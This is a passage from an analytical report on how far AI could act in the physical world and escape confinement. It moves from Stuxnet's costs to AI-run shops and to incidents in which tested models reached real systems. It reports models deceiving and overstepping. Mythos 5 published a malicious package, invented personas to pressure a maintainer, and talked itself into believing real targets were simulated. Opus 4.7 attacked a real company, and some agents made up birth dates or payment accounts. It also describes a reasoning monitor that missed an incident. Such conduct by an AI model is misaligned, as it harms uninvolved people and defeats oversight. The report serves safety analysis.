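Langner counts about 4,000 centrifuges in operation in the summer of 2010. If another 1,000 were out of use for nine months, Iran lost 1,000 × 9 ÷ 4,000, or about 2.3 months of production, which is close to Slayton's estimate. An estimate of two years has to include losses that a count of machines leaves out, such as the time engineers spent looking for the wrong fault.

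Iran also recovered quickly. Its output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while many of the centrifuges were breaking, and stayed at the higher level for months, though well below what the machines should have produced. Iran had another 5,000 centrifuges in stock, and Langner argues that because of these spares, even destroying every working centrifuge at once would not have delayed it by more than two years. Pakistan still built a bomb after an earthquake in 1981 destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges.

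### What the attackers had to know

In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) describes several years of planning and simulation for the attack, which involved the American agencies NSA and CIA and an Israeli military unit, but warns that the sources on this secret operation are opaque and selective.

Stuxnet's cost is also uncertain. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay cites a report that the US government authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. If all of that had gone into Stuxnet, breaking 1,000 centrifuges would have cost $300,000 per centrifuge. But the money was for more than one project, and the sum excludes the agencies' existing staff and equipment. A Dutch press report put the development cost at over a billion dollars, but Cluley, in *Stuxnet: The malware that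 cost a billion dollars to develop?*, finds that figure hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated.

Slayton argues that the main expense was intelligence about the plant. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running an industrial system by word of mouth and never write it down, so an attacker can't steal it from a computer. Getting it takes spies on the ground, which is expensive and risky. Albright and colleagues note that if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers knew things about its motor equipment that the international inspectors who regularly visited the plant did not.

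The attackers also needed somewhere to test the software. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes a New York Times article reporting that Israel tested it on centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's.

Stuxnet infected computers in many countries, but all this preparation had produced an attack designed for one kind of plant, with a particular arrangement of equipment. Rid and McBurney (2012), in *Cyber-Weapons*, suggest that, in general, more destructive software takes more intelligence, time and money to develop and works against fewer targets.

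### Lindsay's argument and Kello's reply

Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argues that Stuxnet gave two powerful states a small advantage over a weaker one, and that turning code into a weapon was so complex that attack was harder, and defence easier, than people generally assumed. In Lindsay's view, these facts contradict the conclusion many people drew from Stuxnet, that software had made it easy for weak attackers to do great physical harm.

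In the 2014 letters, Lindsay adds that secrecy limited the damage. The attackers designed the software to damage the plant gradually, which Lindsay takes as a sign that they feared getting caught. Iran had neglected simple precautions, such as replacing default passwords, and once Stuxnet became public, security experts around the world gave Iran free help and software fixes.

Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, replies that the harm from such attacks had been growing. He lists the disruption of Estonia's banks and government, the destroyed centrifuges, and a virus that disabled tens of thousands of machines at the world's largest oil company. He thinks nothing worse has happened perhaps only because states fear retaliation, and he warns that attackers other than states could start crises that governments can't control. Langner also thinks that similar attacks don't require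 a state's resources, because Stuxnet's tactics were general even though its target was specific.

Lindsay's argument is stronger for damage that has to be both precise and secret, since no one has shown how to repeat, with few resources, what happened at Natanz. Kello's point about retaliation matters more for an AI than for the states he had in mind. Unlike a government, which has cities and power plants to lose, an AI might have little to lose except its host, and perhaps not even that if it has copies elsewhere.

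Aanonsen describes a later version of the same dispute. Lennart Maschmeyer argues that an operation that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Jason Healey answers that attackers can hit many systems at once and that the effects of repeated operations add up. Many copies of an AI could run such operations in parallel. But if each plant needs its own long study, as Natanz did, extra copies help only if an AI can do that study.

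### What AI had made cheaper by 2026

Finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them have become much easier. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), leading AI models can find vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale, which shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use. Stuxnet attacked Siemens S7 controllers, and in August 2026 American agencies, including the FBI, warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against controllers from the same series (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026).

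The scripts target a type of device that played a key role in a wave of attacks on American water systems, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. These are real physical effects, but they are small and temporary, and people chose the targets and directed the attacks. (A later section covers AI agents that reached real organisations without such direction.)

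AI has also made general knowledge about industrial equipment easier to get. One expert Sabin interviewed explained that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, makes a similar point about water treatment plants and factories, whose specialised systems used to deter many hackers. A model trained on a lot of technical writing can supply much of this expertise in minutes.

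Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who used Anthropic's model Claude inside the network of a Mexican water utility. Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target, although it had no prior information about industrial systems. This discovery concerned the utility's network and required no understanding of how its pumps and pipes would respond to a command.

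### Knowledge of a particular plant

A flaw in a controller may let an attacker send commands to a pump. The attacker still has to know which command would do lasting damage, how the rest of the plant would respond, and whether a separate safety system would prevent the damage. At Natanz, the protection system could isolate a failing centrifuge while the others kept running, so damaging some centrifuges did not stop the plant.

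The cybersecurity company Frenos ran the best recent test of whether AI can work with this kind of information. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models made a total of 2,520 attempts to plan a complete attack on an industrial system. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best open-weight model succeeded in 36%.

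The 90 per cent result is striking, but the researchers gave the models information about the potential targets, so the test measures how well a model can combine facts about a plant into a plan. It leaves out the spying that Slayton considers the main expense. The models also only had to produce plans. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check. But it used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder said that better tools could have improved the results.

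AI can probably make some of the spying easier too. An agent inside a company's network could read thousands of drawings, maintenance records and e-mails, and Frenos's co-founder expects AI to map industrial systems more patiently than a human hacker. With enough data, it might also simulate a process well enough to replace some tests on real equipment. It would still miss anything that nobody had written down, and mistakes in a simulation might only show up in the real plant, where staff could notice them.

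Most attackers also need to know less than the Stuxnet attackers did. Natanz had an unusual protection system, and the attackers wanted to do damage for years without anyone noticing. Someone who only wants to interrupt a town's water supply for a few days can use common weaknesses in common equipment and doesn't need to stay hidden. Many operators would also cope less well with a long interruption than Iran, which had thousands of spare centrifuges. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security...* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

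The scarcest information needed to damage a particular plant precisely may still be what its engineers know but have never written down. An AI that can send messages could approach them without a spy, by posing as a supplier with a technical question or offering to pay for advice.

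## An AI that ran a shop through hired people

An AI can pay for advice or anything else only if it has money and can find someone who will accept it. In early 2025, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and gave it a budget, a way to send messages, and people to do the physical work. Claude didn't have to escape confinement to trade, because its operators had given it permission.

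### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial of about a month that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It also answered customers, who were Anthropic staff, on Slack. When the fridge needed filling or inspecting, Claude e-mailed Andon Labs, whose employees did the work for an hourly fee.

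Part of the trial was staged. The e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails, and Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling the model. The trial therefore tested Claude's judgement as a shopkeeper, but not whether Claude could find strangers willing to do business with it.

The shop lost money, mostly for reasons unrelated to Claude's lack of hands. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. When staff began ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Although AI models changed people's minds in the persuasion experiments described earlier, here customers easily talked Claude into discounts and free items. It gave Anthropic employees 25%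 off, even though nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them questioned this, Claude announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

At one point Claude behaved as if it had a body. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, though its e-mail tool could not reach one. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

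### Better tools and a human at the till

In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, took over the shop. Anthropic gave them a web browser, a system for tracking customers and orders, and a display of each item's cost. It also told the model to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most effective changes. Customers paid more and waited longer, and weekly losses largely disappeared, even though the shop had expanded to New York and London.

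Anthropic also added a second AI as the shopkeeper's boss. The boss cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two AIs running on the same model and sharing its weaknesses.

The shopkeeper still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. Staff also stopped two plans that were illegal or unauthorised. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both AIs agreed to it until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. Another colleague pointed out that Claude had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

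When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters there manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

### Agents that hired strangers

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna's duties include hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

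Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants with the camera off. Moneywise reports that Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, had been wary because of AI scams. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that system errors led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and gave about $21,000 to its AI manager, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. WTOP adds that Mona obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

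Mona was worse at knowing what the café needed. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs Mona bought even though the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Anyone standing in the kitchen would have noticed that there was no stove. Mona also repeated orders, but Andon Labs thinks this happened because it forgot old purchases once they no longer fitted in the text it could process at one time.

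By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, including setup costs. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. In November, Tuutti reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost at least as much as the café took in. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a reporter's visit to the San Francisco shop as "no customers, nothing useful, and losing money fast".

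Luna also had little control over its staff. One employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that another was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna moved to dismiss the worker. Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision to dismiss and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Unlike gang members, Luna's workers had no reason to fear their boss or feel loyal to it, and did the job for the wages.

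### Getting a wall painted

Before the shop opened, Luna found painters on Yelp and sent an inquiry. A job like this takes four steps, and the AI depends on people at each one.

An AI that works through people first has to find someone who will take the job. Suppliers sometimes stopped replying to Luna, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name. But an AI can write to many tradespeople at almost no cost. If ten painters each independently have a 30% chance of accepting, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A refusal at this stage usually only delays the work.

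The AI then has to describe the job. A 100-word message can specify the colour, the walls, the date and who will unlock the door, but getting it right is harder for an AI that knows the room only from photographs or what others tell it. If the message doesn't mention a damp patch, a helpful painter might ring to ask about it, as the baristas warned Mona about the eggs, while a less helpful one might paint over it.

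An AI can easily pay with a company card, but only if a company has opened an account and a bank has accepted the company as a customer. The people who run the company can also refuse a purchase. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve Luna's significant purchases.

Finally, somebody has to check the wall. The painter can send a photograph, but it may not show a badly finished corner. Luna can ask an attendant to look, but then has to trust the attendant's report. If the work is poor, an AI can withhold payment or write a bad review, but only a person or a company can take the painter to court.

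A human owner who lives abroad would have much the same trouble. Both the AI and the absent owner lack a reliable person at the shop, and both can hire one.

### Signatures, bank accounts and birth dates

An AI can more easily replace a painter who refuses a job than a person who signs contracts. Andon Labs' founders had to sign the shop's three-year lease, which at $7,500 a month commits them to $270,000, nearly three times the budget they gave Luna. Andon Labs also legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the Stockholm café's website names a registered company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. A company was responsible for the consequences at both businesses, even though Luna and Mona made many of the decisions.

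Andon Labs supplied most of these things in advance for its December 2026 contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had an American bank account, a debit card, e-mail and a way to take card payments. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, so they spent about $4.30 for every dollar they took in, not counting the cost of running the models.

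Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, all through Google ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people, so it had to pay for about 59 clicks per sale instead of 25. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it spent little and sold nothing.

The models still ran into questions about who they were. Some websites asked for a date of birth when they signed up. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. A box that accepts any date stops only an honest AI. A check against a passport would be harder to pass without a person who lends the AI an identity. (The next section includes an agent that tried to buy a phone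 number and failed.)

The models do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending-machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished a year with about $15,500 on average. The real contest probably understates what the models could earn, because three days is a short time for any new business to find customers. But the shop and the café were open for months and still drew few customers.

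Companies that carry an AI's messages can also refuse to carry them. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an ordinary small desktop computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One, Qwen 3.8, sent so many unsolicited e-mails that its providers blocked it, without examining the AI or its host. It then used a payment service to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

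The agents in that trial spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on fees for running the models on remote servers. The computers on the desk were terminals connected to those servers.

### Machines in place of workers

An AI that can operate a machine directly avoids some of the delay of hiring people. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helps people operate a robot. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them a robotics expert, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own program to control it, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

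The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect advice online misled the other team at this step until the organisers gave them a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The test lasted one day and involved only two small teams. Their members used Claude at work every day, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow other people.

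The robot also obeyed a bad instruction. The team using Claude told it to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. A hired worker would have stopped at the table, but an organiser had to catch the robot and switch it off.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. These are the times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

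| Who did the tasks | Total time |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Claude still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but controlled it poorly. People using the hand-held controller had managed to fetch it after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. Claude was much faster than they were at writing code, but worse at making continual small adjustments to a moving object.

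Each new kind of machine normally needs its own connecting software. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers an early version of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a driver, which is software that translates simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). Anthropic says this cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard works with any company's models.

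The driver also produces a file describing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Users can add facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, or let an AI interview them about their equipment. Some of this knowledge used to exist only in paper manuals or in people's heads, as at Natanz. The file saves an agent from finding an engineer to ask, but it covers only one device and doesn't explain how a whole plant behaves.

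Early users report practical gains. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-dose experiment about three times as fast with an agent coordinating the instruments. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. The partners reported these results themselves, and Anthropic selected them for the launch. Anthropic also describes a failure at the biotechnology company Genentech, where Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for software bugs until researchers corrected it.

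Manufacturers can build machines to reject some commands. Strands Agents, which makes software that supports the standard, says that devices declare their limits, safety interlocks and emergency stops, and that agents work within these by default. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that some existing equipment has no programming interface, so agents can't control it directly and a person still has to press the buttons.

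### The price of having no body

Errors make hired work more expensive, but seldom impossible. If failures are independent and the AI can repeat a failed job, the average cost of a success is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ (1 − failure rate)

A $100 errand that fails one time in five costs $125 on average to get done, and one that fails half the time costs $200. An AI with plenty of money can afford this, but Mona made fewer than ten sales on most days and could not afford many wasted orders. The formula also assumes that somebody notices the failure and that the job can be redone, as with a badly painted wall. A second attempt doesn't help if a delivery was needed on a particular day and missed it.

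Delays are harder to remove with money. Claude connected to the robot and completed three other tasks in under ten minutes, but faster computing doesn't make paint dry sooner or get bread delivered before the bakery opens. An AI can reduce the wait by running many errands at once, if it can afford them all.

Luna's dependence on people is more serious where it can't replace them. It could hire another painter, but it couldn't hire another owner if Andon Labs cancelled its card or closed the shop. An AI that earned its own money and had several companies acting for it would be harder to stop, but none of the agents in these trials came close to supporting itself.

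Workers can also refuse only what they recognise as wrong. The painters had an ordinary job from an ordinary shop, and the baristas objected to the eggs because they could see there was no stove. Somebody who receives a parcel and posts it to another address may see nothing to object to, whatever is in it. These trials involved mostly harmless work, so they provide little evidence about how many people would refuse a harmful task that an AI described as routine.

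## Test machines that were connected to the internet by mistake

Andon Labs deliberately gave Luna and Mona internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had been online during tests on machines that the company believed were cut off from the internet. This accident comes closer than any planned experiment to showing what capable AI agents do when they have internet access and nobody knows it.

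On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

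### An exercise in attacking

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, which people also use to train security experts. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic had therefore asked the models to carry out an attack. To measure what they could do, it had also left out the filters and monitoring that normally stop its public models from carrying out attacks. The tested models still had their ordinary safety training.

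Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. These exercises often include realistic details, so a model could not have known from a convincing company website alone that it had left the simulation.

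In August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four incidents, which took place in seven runs. The January run reached the internet by the same route as a later run, so that route had probably been open for months.

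The six runs in the first review amount to about one in 23,500. This rate isn't the chance that a model with an open connection will attack outsiders, because many of the other runs may have had no working connection. The British tests described below give a better idea of that chance.

### What the models reached

| Model | What it reached | What it concluded about its target | What ended the run |
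|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine and one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Several hundred rows of a company's production data | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its software package, and a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
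| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning some 9,000 targets | Simulated, then real | The model stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious. The fictional company in the exercise had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real company in all four runs. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 hadn't chosen as a target or even known about. That system leaked login details, which the model used to get further into the company's systems.

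In each run, one copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The three incidents in the July report required only basic techniques. None of the four incidents caused any reported physical damage, but the models read, changed or deleted data belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests.

### What limited the damage

Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to open an account. It decided on its plan within its first 70 actions, but it thought it needed a phone number and failed several times to get money for one. It eventually found a way to do without the number and published the package after about 1,400 of its 1,881 actions. The identity check delayed the model but did not stop it. This is consistent with Andon Labs' contest, where a made-up date of birth was sometimes enough to satisfy online businesses.

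According to Anthropic, PyPI's own security systems then removed the package. Anthropic also believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. If so, the package reached only machines prepared for malicious code, yet one of them still leaked its login details. An hour was apparently too short for the package to reach ordinary programmers.

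Two of the four models stopped only because of limits on the test. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out, and the early Opus 4.6 used up the tokens Anthropic had allowed it. An AI running on an unsupervised host might have neither limit.

The research model, the newest of the four, stopped without being told to when it recognised the name of a real company and decided that the company was outside the exercise. Anthropic most wanted to see this behaviour, but it may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 68% chance within 200. But a model that has once convinced itself to continue may do so every time, in which case its chance of stopping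 would hardly rise with more actions. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The victims did not stop anything, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified the PyPI package, apparently in early August. By then Anthropic had announced the incident, so people knew there was something to look for.

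### A faulty set-up or faulty models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. Anthropic had given the models false information about their situation and the task of attacking the systems they found. It saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own. None had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape, and none needed to break out, because the connection was open.

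By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. The models had often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the company now thought it should not have treated these statements as good evidence of what they believed. It also identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

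The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in the results of only 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise a real system, but mostly failed to do so once it had a plan that depended on whether the system was real.

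The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

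Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. Researchers tested this by changing what the model saw in reruns:

- With no changes, it acted against the company's systems in 69% of reruns.
- With a record showing that the business had existed for years, the figure was 67%.
- With a notice on the company's system forbidding access, it fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than changing anything.
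- With a direct instruction from the operator, it fell to zero.

A clear instruction therefore limits such a model, at least at first. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it.

Some of the evidence still supports Anthropic's first explanation. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the exercise, and tried to quit. A set-up error kept the quit command from working, and the model tried seven more times. The research model also lost its target, because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic reran the test and told the model it could quit without a penalty, it always quit soon after discovering that the target was gone. Both models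 might have left outsiders alone if the tests had given them a working way to stop.

In these reruns, the researchers altered the transcripts, started from the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results, so differences between the conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, which was true here, so it is unclear what they would do on the real internet.

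Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first phase was to last eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

For confinement, which fault was greater matters less than why the models affected outsiders. They did so because they had an exercise they couldn't complete and a connection that nobody had closed. They were trying to finish the exercise, whereas people who worry about AI boxing usually imagine an AI that wants to get out, like Vinge's prisoner.

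### British tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident at about the same time, but it had provided the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a comparison of two simulated networks on which AI agents had to solve a security challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

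In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's runs, which leaves one run for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
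|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The agents stayed within bounds in 112 runs, so an open connection was not enough by itself to cause trouble. But Mythos 5's rate of one run in five is high. The runs were also not fully independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. Copies of an AI that start separately can therefore help each other through any public website they can all reach.

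In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but the person who maintains it decides which to accept. The model invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

This is one of the few cases in which an AI has tried, without instructions to deceive anyone, to talk a real gatekeeper into letting something through. Several differences from Yudkowsky's role-plays helped the human. The maintainer had not promised to keep talking for two hours, could examine the code instead of relying on the agent's description, and had a project to protect. In another instance, a member of the public who suspected the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but warned that in several cases harm was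 narrowly avoided through people's alertness rather than any technical barrier.

AISI's security team detected the problem on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring of what the agents did during the tests. AISI's quick response after the alarm, compared with the months Anthropic took to learn of its own incidents, shows how much a fast response depends on having an alarm.

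The test set-up contributed here too, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

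### Believed and actual isolation

Irregular's test machines had no air gap, unlike Natanz, where people carried Stuxnet across a real one. The mistaken belief that the machines were isolated made the open connection more dangerous. Anthropic did not watch the runs closely as they happened, partly because an exercise with only fictional targets seemed to carry little risk. It also told the models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to assume that every real website they found was part of the exercise.

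Anthropic tested several new monitors on the transcripts. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably, and the filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked the three incidents from the July report. Those filters apply to ordinary users, so the incidents are poor evidence of what Claude does in everyday use and better evidence of what a model can do when isolation is its only safeguard and fails.

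Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Small chances of error add up across many environments, as small chances of persuasion do across many listeners. Suppose, for illustration, that each environment has a one in 100 chance of being wrongly connected to the internet, and that the errors are independent. Across 100 environments, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. A separate check that catches nine out of ten errors would reduce this to about 10%. Mistakes of this general kind are not rare. When Anthropic searched recent tests in its own environments, it found various configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

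Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to get out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models given an impossible task tend to look for one outside the test environment. The instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first still applies if somebody has connected the machine by mistake. The second would then be false and may lead the model to doubt that the internet it finds is real.

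AISI has also tightened its controls, and open internet access is no longer standard in its security tests. In its October account of the investigation, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Where the models ran

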